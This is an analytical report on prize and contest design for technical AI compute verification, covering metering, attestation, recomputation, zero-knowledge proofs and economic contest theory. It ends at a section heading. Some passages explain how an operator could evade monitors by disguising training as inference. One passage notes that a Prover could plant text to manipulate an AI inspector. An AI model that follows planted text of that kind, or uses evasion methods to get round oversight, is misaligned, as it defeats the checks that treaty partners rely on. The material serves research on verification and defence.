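# Prize design for technical AI verification

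## What AI verification is and what a prize can pay for

AI verification means checking claims about how someone uses AI hardware or models without having to trust whoever makes the claim. It is modeled on arms control. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points to the last years of the Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles widened the range of treaties that the two sides could accept, including the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. AI verification mostly involves checking computing, because data and algorithms are easy to copy, while the chips that train and run large models are physical objects that draw a lot of power. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

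Computer scientists also use "verification" to mean proving a property of a neural network, such as that no small change to a photograph of a stop sign will alter the label the network gives it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) covers work of this kind, called formal verification, on language models. In this report, "AI verification" means checking what somebody's chips did rather than proving what a model would do.

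### One claim, and how to cheat on it

One claim that AI verification might check is "this cluster ran only inference this month". A cluster is a set of AI chips in a data centre that work together. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. Two governments, or two companies, might agree to use certain clusters only for inference, so that use of existing AI can spread while the training of more powerful models is delayed. In the literature, the party making the claim is the Prover and the party checking it is the Verifier. In a two-sided deal, each party has both roles.

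An inspector with full access to the building could probably verify the Prover's claim, but would also see the Prover's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its methods and its customers' requests. The Verifier may also need to keep its tests secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a Prover who knows a test in detail can "teach to the test", passing it while defeating its purpose.

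A Prover that trains in secret gets a better model while its rival keeps to the agreement. The simplest way to cheat is to train a model and declare the work as inference. A more careful Prover mixes training with inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes several disguises, including one that inserts small weight updates between stretches of inference, which slows training.

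The Prover can also train on undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats this as a large, separate problem. It cites a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites and located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Finding the rest depends on satellites, supply-chain records and intelligence agencies. The methods below apply to clusters the Verifier already knows about.

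Even there, "only" is the hard part of the claim to verify, because showing that some inference took place is much easier than showing that nothing else did.

### Five families of method

Metering means attaching devices to the outside of the machines, for instance on the power feed, and using the readings to infer what kind of work the chips are doing. This inference is called workload classification. Training tends to draw more power, in large synchronised peaks, while serving users draws less power at a steadier rate. Classification works well when the operator is honest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) confirms that the problem is solvable with an honest operator.

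A dishonest operator is another matter, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out why. They split the energy that a meter records into parts:

total energy = (energy per declared operation × declared operations) + (energy per hidden operation × hidden operations) + overhead

The Verifier knows the total energy used and the declared operations. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the Prover controls. So the Prover can run the declared work with little energy, let the Verifier assume it took more, and use the difference for hidden work.

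Kimpson and colleagues studied Nvidia A100 chips and assumed that the Verifier had a perfect meter. They found that, in the worst case, the reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's whole declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format. This bound is deliberately cautious, but a cheating schedule that used the same energy as an honest run still hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. With all the extra restrictions they considered, including a Verifier who can re-run the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059. If that figure held for a cluster of 100,000 chips, the Verifier still could not rule out hidden work equal to that of 5,900 chips.

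Attestation puts the check inside the chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. At start-up the chip confirms that its firmware has a valid signature, and it can then issue a signed report of the software it has loaded. On the inference-only cluster, the report would identify the approved model and the program that serves it, and a training program would produce a different report. Nvidia already sells a version of this as Confidential Computing. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on data that each side kept private. He thinks the technology is good enough to start with for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against the United States or China.

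*AViD Workshop 2026*, the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting that May, adds that current versions mostly cannot handle the largest models, and that everyone has to trust the chipmaker and its handling of the keys. Chips that would count their own operations for a treaty are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough are in use.

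In recomputation, the Verifier checks the Prover's declared work by re-running a small sample of it. The Prover must first commit to its records, so that it cannot change them later without detection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that taps the cables between the data centre and the outside world and computes hashes of all the traffic. These hashes are short fingerprints that no longer match if anyone alters the record. The Verifier holds only the fingerprints and picks some at random. The Prover then gives the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared model produces the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs.

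The sampling takes little work. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are.

Recomputation is difficult for two reasons. The first is that the same model does not always give exactly the same output on the same input, since GPUs may add numbers in a different order and round differently. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, addressed this by comparing compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations that tolerate small discrepancies. In their own tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The second difficulty is where to rerun the computation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify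 International Agreements About AI Development*, called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side rerun the sample on hardware it trusts and that the two sides then compare results.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids re-running the model altogether. The Prover attaches to an answer a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced it, and whoever checks the proof learns nothing else about the model. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a rival scheme, estimates that making such a proof takes minutes of computing per query for large language models. Speakers at the AViD workshop were more hopeful. They said that the overhead has shrunk over the past two years and that real-time proofs for frontier models look increasingly plausible in the coming years. Security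 is also a concern, as Kimpson and colleagues cite work in which a "hollow" model passed proofs of inference with little computing. Even if every answer had a valid proof, the proofs would not show what the chips did between answers.

The last family is the trusted AI inspector, an AI system that reads the Prover's sensitive records, reports something as short as "the agreement was not breached", and then has its memory wiped. It could in principle check claims that no power meter could, such as claims about what the inference was for. But it also gives the Prover a new way to cheat, because the Prover writes the material the inspector reads and can plant text there to manipulate it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, expects "a constant cat-and-mouse game". Scher and Thiergart thought the approach would need favourable developments in AI itself.

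None of the five settles "only inference" on its own, but they can be combined. Recomputation or a cryptographic proof can establish that the declared work ran, which Kimpson and colleagues had to assume, and a meter can then limit how much else ran beside it.

### How far along the field is

IFP writes that "barely 50 people" work on technical AI verification worldwide, and calls that an optimistic count. The AViD workshop drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, though some of them may not work on verification. The experiments are also small. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* uses 1,610 recordings from a probe on one GPU, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from one Nvidia H200. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a network tap, and estimate that building it would take a small team of engineers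 a few months.

Forecasts vary widely. Harack and colleagues judged that rules about computation in data centres could not be verified in 2025 but could be after five years of serious effort. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board on building verification into hardware gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Ansari's review suggests one reason for the spread. The mechanisms ready for use today mostly suit cooperative settings, such as a cloud company monitoring its own customers, and those a treaty between rivals would need most are the least developed.

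### Who carries the risk

A sponsor who wants to speed this up can fund research in several ways, which differ mainly in who bears the loss if the work fails and who must define success in advance.

| Way to pay | Who gets the money, and when | Who bears the risk of failure | Who specifies the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A chosen team, in advance | The funder | Mostly the researchers, in their proposal |
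| Contract | A chosen team, usually as it delivers | Both sides, as the terms provide | The buyer, in a specification |
| In-house team | The sponsor's own staff, as salary | The sponsor | The sponsor, who can change it at any time |
| Inducement prize | Whoever reaches the goal, afterwards | The entrants | The sponsor, before anyone starts |

The field already uses some of these. The AViD organisers offered quick research grants in 2026, and the companies Amodo and Lucid Computing and the research institute RAND were hiring engineers to build prototypes. IFP argues that prizes are worth adding because they suit technical problems where a sponsor can state a clear goal but cannot pick the best team or approach in advance, and because they let funders aim high without risking much money.

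The funder saves money this way, but the entrants bear the risk instead. That risk can be large in AI verification because, by IFP's own figures, one state-of-the-art AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a contest lends out hardware or gives teams a budget, the funder takes back part of the risk, and the contest becomes more like a grant with a prize at the end.

The clear goal is the harder condition to meet. A prize needs a scoring rule, the published procedure that turns an entry into a rank or a payment. For a detector of hidden training, the rule might give a point for each hidden run caught and subtract one for each false alarm on honest inference. Without the penalty, a program that labels every power recording "training" would win all the prize money. Entrants will also tune their programs to the examples they have, so a careful sponsor keeps a held-out test, in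 this case recordings that no entrant has seen.

A real cheat would adapt to the detector, but recordings made in advance cannot, so some contests use live opponents. The red team tries to break or deceive the system, for instance by hiding a training run from the meter. The blue team builds the meter and tries to catch the red team's attempts.

For some problems, nobody can yet write a scoring rule. A problem is pre-paradigmatic when researchers do not agree on what a solution would look like or how to test one. IFP mentions a mock agreement that would allow some further training only if it aims to make the model better aligned with human intentions. IFP concedes that this condition may be impossible to verify even in principle, and it is hard to see what a judge would measure. Sorting power recordings into training and inference is a far better-defined task. Much of the field lies between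 these two examples. Cankaya, for example, released his working paper partly to learn where researchers disagree about objectives and which attackers to plan for.

A sponsor can also split a hard problem into cascading tiers, a series of paid problems of rising difficulty in which solving one helps with the next. The first tier might require a classifier that can tell training from inference on one chip when the operator is honest, the second one that still works when the operator disguises the workload, and the third one that does so across a whole cluster running many jobs at once.

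In 2026 IFP proposed prizes for AI verification, ranging from small ones for well-specified problems to a contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements and catch one another cheating. Whether these prizes would be worth the money depends on when a contest produces something usable and when a grant, a contract or an in-house team would do better. There is a good deal of evidence on this from other fields.

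## Two prize designs proposed for AI verification

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work. IFP responded with a report, *Preparing for AI Research Automation*, which makes 23 recommendations. IFP uses "pacing" to mean moving chips and staff away from the riskiest automated research and towards serving customers or making AI safer. Rivals would probably agree to that only if each could check what the other was doing, so six of the recommendations concern verification, including one to hold prize competitions. Everything in the report is still a proposal, and the government, AI companies and donors would have to create the contests, the organisation to run them and the machines it needs.

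### The consortium and its machines

IFP writes that no organisation has a mandate to make sure verification tools can be deployed if someone needs them soon. It wants a new AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) to do this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would lead the consortium with industry. The consortium would decide which claims its members want to verify and by when, award grants, set up test hardware and launch the prizes.

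A prize needs a goal, so its designers must first choose which claims to verify. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists "inference only" first among its example claims. But Amodo, which builds verification hardware, says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most.

A rack-scale system, in which many chips work as one machine, can cost over $3 million, and IFP thinks an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP wants the consortium to obtain hardware from AI companies and cloud providers and let researchers use it freely, including by tampering with verification devices and breaking them. A team that rents chips through an ordinary cloud service cannot clip a probe to the chips' power cables. Lucid Computing already runs a testbed of this kind, with a government-funded red team.

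### Small prizes for well-specified problems

IFP's first design is an ordinary inducement prize that is cheap to run. Entrants get no continuous access to hardware and no money in advance, so the sponsor does not have to choose among them beforehand. IFP suggests two problems to start with.

One proposed prize is for workload classification. Entrants would receive readings from a data centre, such as power draw, chip utilisation and temperature, and have to say whether the chips were doing pre-training (the first large stage of training), reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which the model learns from scored attempts) or inference. A sponsor can specify this problem because it can run the workloads itself and so know the right answers.

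Classification already works well on honest operators, so IFP wants the prizes to reward resistance to tampering, which is harder to specify. A sponsor can record disguised workloads and include them in the test, but somebody has to invent the disguises, and the winning program may miss ones that weren't in the test. An operator can also interfere with the meter itself. A prize without hardware can do little about this, because nobody can test a tamper-resistant enclosure by analysing a file of power readings.

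The other problem is to make cryptographic proofs of AI computations faster to produce. A computer can do much of the judging. The sponsor fixes a model, a set of prompts and a machine, and a program checks whether each proof is valid and measures how long it took to produce. IFP cites the precedent of ZPrize, an industry-funded series of contests to speed up zero-knowledge cryptography.

Any such prize would now have to start from a better baseline. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a proof system that Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. On one Nvidia H100 chip, it handles about 110 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that rate, a request of 1,024 tokens takes roughly nine seconds, whereas *TensorCommitments*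 had estimated minutes per query for large models. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds. The overhead per GPU is still high, at about 72 times, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load the team tested.

How much overhead is acceptable depends on how many replies need a proof. If the Prover had to record every reply and then prove a random one in a thousand, chosen afterwards, an overhead of 72 times would add only about 7% to its computing. If every reply needed a proof, the same overhead would be prohibitive. A sponsor would have to choose between these uses before setting an overhead target.

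FlashProve also shows the limits of automatic judging. Entrants who only speed up the existing prover could submit their proofs to Anthropic's published verifier. A new protocol would need a new verifier, and experts would have to check that it can't be fooled. Even for FlashProve, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally proven protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), the company thinks such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. Anthropic developed FlashProve through in-house research with partners, not a contest.

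### The adversarial grand challenge

The second design, the contest over mock agreements, gives each team a real cluster. IFP says Lucid Computing and others are developing the idea.

The consortium would first ask AI companies and governments which agreements might be useful one day. It would then invite teams, which could include AI companies and national AI institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Each team would submit a design for a verification system, and a panel of judges and experts would attack the designs on paper, which IFP calls conceptual red-teaming. This would narrow a large field to a few teams, and it can also reveal weaknesses that a live contest would probably miss. For example, experts can consider what would happen if someone blackmailed an employee or planted a back door in a chip before delivery, which contestants are unlikely to do.

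The best teams would each get a research budget and full access to a small cluster, for example one drawing less than one megawatt. They would run real training, reinforcement learning or inference on the cluster. Industry would supply the hardware, possibly with money from philanthropists. If four teams each received one rack at IFP's price of over $3 million, the equipment would cost more than $12 million before any prizes were awarded.

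The teams would then work through a series of mock agreements. One would allow only inference, while others would forbid running a specified model or its close variants, forbid inference on gain-of-function virology (work that makes viruses more dangerous), or require a particular safety control. In each round, a team could win a prize by breaking the agreement without any other participant catching it, or by proving that another team had broken it.

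Teams could install any verification device on their own clusters, but could install one on a rival's cluster only if both sides agreed. This rule is realistic, since no state would let a rival attach equipment without permission, but it also gives a team that plans to cheat a reason to refuse the best device. Because refusing every device would otherwise be the easiest way to win, each mock agreement would have to specify which devices both sides must accept.

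It is also unclear who would enter. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, published in August 2026, Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimates that about 15 engineers work full-time in the field worldwide, well below IFP's figure of 50 people. He counts fewer than three projects with more than five full-time staff. A contest with several teams would occupy most of the people already building these tools unless it also attracted people from fields such as cybersecurity, as IFP hopes prizes will.

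### What each team would earn

Suppose two teams agree to run only inference for a month. Each team acts as both Prover and Verifier, but it is simpler to consider only one direction, in which the Verifier may accuse the Prover of training.

IFP describes two prizes, one for cheating without being caught and one for proving that somebody cheated, but gives no amounts. The points in the table below are invented for illustration, and each is worth a fixed sum of money. The middle column has only IFP's two prizes, while the right-hand column adds a reward for honest play and some penalties.

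| Illustration: what happens | Two prizes only (Prover / Verifier) | With penalties (Prover / Verifier) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest play: the Prover runs only inference and the Verifier makes no accusation | 0 / 0 | +20 / +20 |
| Undetected cheating: the Prover trains in secret and the Verifier misses it | +100 / 0 | +100 / −100 |
| Detected cheating: the Prover trains in secret and the Verifier proves it | 0 / +100 | −100 / +100 |
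| False accusation: the Prover runs only inference, the Verifier accuses it and the judges reject the charge | 0 / 0 | +20 / −200 |

With only two prizes, a Prover would earn nothing by playing honestly and, at worst, nothing by cheating, so every team would have reason to train in secret every month. The contest would then contain few or no honest clusters, and nobody would learn how often a method accuses an innocent operator. To prevent this, the organiser could pay teams for honest play or draw lots in secret to decide which teams should cheat.

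A Verifier also loses nothing if the judges reject its accusation, so it should accuse on the slightest suspicion. IFP requires proof, but this helps only to the extent that the judges can tell proof from suspicion. If re-running the declared model gives a completely different output from the recorded one, that is strong evidence. An odd power reading is much weaker evidence, because an honest cluster may produce one too.

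The two prizes also reward collusion. The teams earn a combined 100 points whenever the Prover cheats, whether or not the Verifier catches it. They could agree that the Verifier will ignore the cheating, or that the Prover will leave evidence of it, and then split the money without either team having to invent anything.

With the penalties in the right-hand column, one team now loses what the other gains when the Prover cheats, so the pair earns nothing in total, compared with 40 points for honest play. A Prover acting alone would cheat only if it thought its chance of being caught was below 40%. At exactly 40%, cheating earns an average of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 points, the same as honest play.

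But the penalty for missing a cheat pushes the Verifier towards accusing people. Let *q* be the probability that the Prover is cheating. Assume also that the Verifier can prove any real cheating and that the judges always rule correctly. The Verifier's average earnings are then:

accuse: 100*q* − 200(1 − *q*)

stay silent: 20(1 − *q*) − 100*q*

Accusing gives a Verifier the higher expected score once *q* is above about 52%. If the penalty for a false accusation were 50 points instead of 200, that threshold would fall to 26%, and a Verifier would score better by accusing some teams that were probably innocent. To make a Verifier wait until it was 90% sure, the organiser would have to set the penalty at 1,780 points.

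No calculation can show which threshold is right. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the same difficulty in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The article argues that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The organisers of a mock agreement would have to make a similar choice on a smaller scale, and a method that won under a lenient standard might be useless under a strict one.

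Two gaps remain even with the penalties. If the organiser pays by final rank among several teams instead of by points, one team can deliberately lose to an ally. The judges also need a way to learn about cheating that nobody detected. A Prover could give them its plan under seal and hand over the trained model afterwards, but IFP does not specify a procedure.

The contest would also provide little evidence of how often states would cheat, though it would help show whether a method catches cheating. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models rival states that can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. In the model, a state is partly deterred from cheating if it expects to share in a catastrophe it helps to cause. Contestants would be cheating for money, without fear of such a catastrophe.

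### Legal authority and foreign trust

US federal agencies can already run contests like these under the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 (15 U.S.C. § 3719), which authorises agency heads to offer prizes for reaching a stated goal. An agency may have a private nonprofit administer the competition. Federal appropriations or private funds may cover both the prize money and the running costs, and other agencies may contribute. IFP wants CAISI to lead the verification prizes and philanthropists to fund them, possibly with some federal money.

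The law also forbids an agency head from giving a private donor special consideration in return for a donation. This would need care in the grand challenge, because IFP expects industry to supply the hardware and also lists AI companies among the possible teams. CAISI has a similar conflict, because it would head the competitions and might appoint the judges, but IFP also names it as a possible entrant. IFP does not explain how to keep these roles separate.

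IFP acknowledges two other weaknesses. It thinks it "virtually impossible" for a mock competition to produce attacks as strong as those of a leading state's intelligence service. The contest could therefore show that some devices are not ready for a treaty, but professionals may still be able to easily defeat a device that withstood every contestant. IFP recommends the contest as better than developing tools with no opponent at all, and wants intelligence agencies to do their own red-teaming as well.

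The other weakness is that US government involvement may make foreign governments trust the technology less. IFP writes that other governments would ideally take part in the research or at least be able to see it, but it considers a quick start more important than international buy-in. That priority is reasonable for an agreement among American companies but riskier for one with China. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology, though it quotes no Chinese official. IFP suggests that the US and Chinese governments use their AI dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each would use, but does not propose a joint contest.

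### Other plans since August 2026

Nobody appears to have announced or opened a prize for AI verification between August and early December 2026. Even IFP doubts that prizes would show how to fit the parts together in a working data centre at an acceptable cost, so it wants the consortium to build such a data centre. It also wants two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to pay for prototypes and basic science that are too far from the market for companies to fund on their own.

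Milton wants the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute to start a verification team, award early grants and host joint experiments with companies and other governments. His plan doesn't include a prize. The institute's staff could try to disguise training as inference on a system that Amodo is building. This is much the same test as the "inference only" round of IFP's contest, but with salaried experts instead of competitors. Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification research aimed at international coordination, and that a £10 million project would put the UK in the lead. He admits that he is "talking our own book", since his company would benefit.

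Two proposals from November 2026 rely on auditors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) details how companies would log and classify their workloads. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown.

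## What economic theory says about contests

Economists treat a prize as one of several ways to pay for an invention. *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts. The choice among them depends mostly on who knows what the research will cost and what its result will be worth.

A patent suits an invention whose value the inventor can judge better than any official. The inventor decides whether the likely sales justify the research, so the government doesn't need to estimate either. But the patent holder has a monopoly and charges more, so some people who would have benefited go without. A prize avoids the monopoly, but the sponsor has to set the amount in advance and so needs a good idea of what the invention is worth. The sponsor doesn't need to know what the research costs, because teams that do know can decide whether to enter. A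 contract requires the most knowledge, since the sponsor has to judge the cost, the value and the researchers, but it lets the sponsor control how many teams work on the problem. Patents and prizes can both attract too many teams, because each considers its own chance of winning and ignores how much it lowers the others' chances.

*Prizes vs Patents*, an online review of this literature, concludes that public rewards work best for inventions that are easy to define and very valuable to society. Maurer and Scotchmer are more cautious and argue that one can compare such mechanisms only within a specific creative environment.

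Patents are a poor fit for AI verification because the buyers would be a few governments and companies, most of which would buy only after signing an agreement that does not yet exist. That leaves prizes and contracts. A government probably knows better than an engineer what a working verification method would be worth to it, and the engineer knows better what the method would cost to build, which favours a prize. A prize also helps a sponsor who doesn't know whom to hire, but this argument is weaker here than in other fields. If Milton is right that about 15 engineers work full-time on AI verification, a sponsor could interview all of them. A prize has more to offer if the winner might come from outside the field.

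### Why contestants hold back

A contract also has to be enforceable. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) starts from two common problems. A sponsor can't observe how hard researchers work, and nobody can prove to a court how good their result is. A sponsor could therefore call good work bad and refuse to pay. In a research tournament, the sponsor promises a fixed sum to whoever does best by a set date. It owes the same amount whichever entry it picks, so it gains nothing by lying about quality.

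Taylor distinguished a tournament from a race, in which the sponsor fixes the standard and pays the first team to meet it. A prize for the first classifier to catch 99% of disguised training runs would be a race, whereas a tournament might reward whichever cryptographic prover is fastest on 1 June.

Taylor found that a tournament should not be open to everyone, because each contestant puts in less effort as the number of contestants grows. The standard lottery contest shows why. Each team decides how much to spend, and its chance of winning is its share of total spending. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, derived this rule from a simple model of research in which teams pay for independent tries, each equally likely to be the best, and the best try wins. A team that makes a third of all the tries therefore has a one-in-three chance of winning.

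Let the prize be *V*. If a team spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*, the team expects to make:

*V* × *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

The team should keep spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *VY* / (*x* + *Y*)² = 1. If there are *n* equal teams, then *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives:

spending per team = (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*²

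expected net gain per team = *V* / *n* − (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*² = *V* / *n*²

The table applies these formulas to a prize of $1 million. The last column subtracts a fixed cost of $300,000 per team for hardware, which a team must pay before its first try.

| Teams | Research spending per team | Total research spending | Expected net gain per team | Expected net gain after buying hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
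| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | −$50,000 |
| 3 | $222,000 | $667,000 | $111,000 | −$189,000 |
| 5 | $160,000 | $800,000 | $40,000 | −$260,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $10,000 | −$290,000 |

With ten teams instead of two, total spending rises but each team spends about a third as much, so the sponsor gets more research in smaller pieces. That matters if the problem needs one large effort. If a working network tap costs $200,000 to build, for example, three teams would each spend enough to finish one, but four teams would each spend only $187,500.

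### Who should pay for the hardware

The last column supports lending hardware. If each team had to buy a $300,000 server, even two teams competing for $1 million would each expect to lose $50,000, so at least one should not enter. If only one entered, it could win unopposed and would have little reason to do more than the minimum.

*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) shows that, in contests of this kind, at most √(*V*/*F*) teams can enter without expecting a loss, where *V* is the prize and *F* is each team's fixed cost. Here, with a $1 million prize and a fixed cost of $300,000, the limit is about 1.8. Attracting *n* teams therefore requires a prize of *n*²*F*, which is $1.2 million for two teams and $4.8 million for four. If each of those four had to buy a $3 million rack for the grand challenge, the prize would have to be $48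 million. The sponsor could instead spend $12 million on racks to lend to the teams, plus whatever prize it chose to offer.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of lending hardware, because a $48 million prize would also lead to far more research than a small one. But lending makes a modest contest possible, and the sponsor can reuse the machines in the next one. Terwiesch and Xu also conclude that a sponsor may gain by paying part of the entrants' fixed costs.

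The calculation assumes that every team has to buy its hardware and can't resell it. An AI company that already owns thousands of chips has almost no fixed cost. Without loans, a verification prize might therefore attract mainly AI companies, whose claims the methods are supposed to check.

Unequal costs also weaken the competition among those who do enter. Suppose an AI company competes with a university team that pays twice as much for each try. In the lottery contest, each spends about $222,000, compared with $250,000 if their costs were equal, and the university wins only a third of the time. A third team would not enter if its tries cost three times as much as the company's, even if someone lent it the hardware.

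One remedy is to handicap the company. If the organiser counted each of its tries as half a try, both teams would go back to spending $250,000, and the total number of tries would rise by an eighth. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, found that a sponsor should handicap the most efficient contestant. They assumed that nobody can verify effort or quality, that contestants can't profit by selling the invention and that the sponsor can't charge them in advance. In their preferred design, the sponsor invites two suppliers to develop something and then lets each name the prize it wants, so that they compete on price as well as quality. Fu and Wu later showed that levelling the playing field is not the best policy in general. In a verification contest, a handicap would have to affect only who gets the money, because a government choosing equipment for a treaty would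 still want the best design.

### When more entrants help

So far extra entrants look like a nuisance, but that changes when nobody can predict which attempt will succeed. Suppose each team makes one attempt, and its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* scores is below some level *s* only if all of them are, which has probability *s*^*n*. It follows that the expected best score is:

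*n* / (*n* + 1)

If teams' scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected best score is 0.5 with one team, 0.67 with two, 0.8 with four and 0.9 with nine. It rises because the sponsor has more attempts to choose from, even though no team has become better. The gain from each extra team shrinks quickly, from about 0.08 for the third to less than 0.01 for the eleventh.

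This example holds each team's effort fixed, whereas in the lottery contest effort falls as teams join. To combine the two effects, suppose a try costs $10,000 and the prize is again $1 million. Two teams would make 25 tries each, or 50 in all. Ten teams would make only nine each, but 90 in all, so the expected best score rises from 50/51 to 90/91. More entrants still help, but only slightly. They would help more if scores had no upper limit and an occasional try was far better than the rest.

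Terwiesch and Xu analyzed when to open a contest to everyone for three kinds of problem. In trial-and-error projects, the goal is clear but nobody can tell whether an idea works without testing it, as might be the case when looking for features of a power recording that reveal disguised training. In ideation projects, the sponsor judges submissions by taste, much as a panel would when comparing verification systems on paper. If only the best submission matters to the sponsor, both kinds of contest should be open to anyone and free to enter. The third kind is routine engineering, such as adapting a proof system to another chip, where the result depends on skill and effort rather than luck. Open entry can still be best there if skill varies enough among possible entrants. If the sponsor cares about the average submission instead of the best one, it should restrict entry in all three cases.

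Fullerton and McAfee reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the best number of competitors is two for a large class of tournaments. They describe research much as Terwiesch and Xu do in their trial-and-error model, but the conclusions differ because of who ends up paying the fixed costs.

Fullerton and McAfee's sponsor wants a given amount of research and auctions the right to compete. Teams bid away their expected profit to get in, so the sponsor recovers that profit and, in effect, pays what the work actually costs. If the teams are equally efficient, the sponsor's total bill is:

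cost of the research + number of teams × fixed cost

If the research costs $500,000 in total and each team has a fixed cost of $300,000, the sponsor would pay $1.1 million with two teams and $2 million with five, for the same number of tries. No team would pay to enter at these prices, so the sponsor would have to subsidize entry instead of charging a fee. One team would be cheaper, but it would have no competition. The result also holds when teams differ in efficiency, as long as the least efficient team's costs, relative to the average, don't fall as the sponsor admits more teams.

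Terwiesch and Xu instead assume that the prize is fixed and that entrants pay their own fixed costs, so each additional team adds research at no extra cost to the sponsor.

IFP's two designs call for different entry rules. A team that analyses a file of power readings needs little more than an ordinary computer, so a prize for workload classification should be open to anyone. In the grand challenge, the sponsor supplies a cluster to every finalist, so each additional finalist costs millions. Theory supports IFP's plan to cut the field to a few teams before handing out hardware.

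### One prize or several

A sponsor also has to decide whether to give all the money to the winner. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) studies contests in which each participant privately knows their own ability and the highest effort wins. It assumes that the sponsor wants to maximize expected effort. If each extra unit of effort is no harder for participants than the last, the sponsor should offer a single first prize. If extra effort gets steadily harder, several prizes may be better.

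In AI verification, each extra unit of effort plausibly costs a team more than the last, because the field has only a few dozen people to hire from and the team's own engineers can work only so many hours. If so, a larger first prize would buy little extra work from the leading team, and the money might produce more work as a second prize that keeps a weaker team trying.

The best way to divide the prize money also depends on luck. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, found that a single prize produces the most total effort when extreme strokes of luck are very rare. When they are more common, sharing the money among several ranks produces more effort. If first place usually goes to a team that stumbled on something extraordinary, working a little harder barely changes who wins.

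These models generally assume that teams care only about their average earnings. Terwiesch and Xu make this assumption when they recommend a single prize for trial-and-error and ideation projects. In the ten-team contest above, each team spends $90,000 for a one-in-ten chance of $1 million. A large company may accept that gamble because it can afford to lose the money. A start-up with six months of cash may not, even though it would gain $10,000 on average. Smaller prizes for runners-up, or payments for intermediate steps, would make the gamble easier to accept.

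Terwiesch and Xu also found that a sponsor can get better results by making the payment depend on performance. For example, a sponsor could pay a fixed amount each time a contestant halves the time needed to produce a cryptographic proof. This requires a measure of performance that everyone accepts, which is easier to find for speed than for security.

### Whether to show rivals' progress

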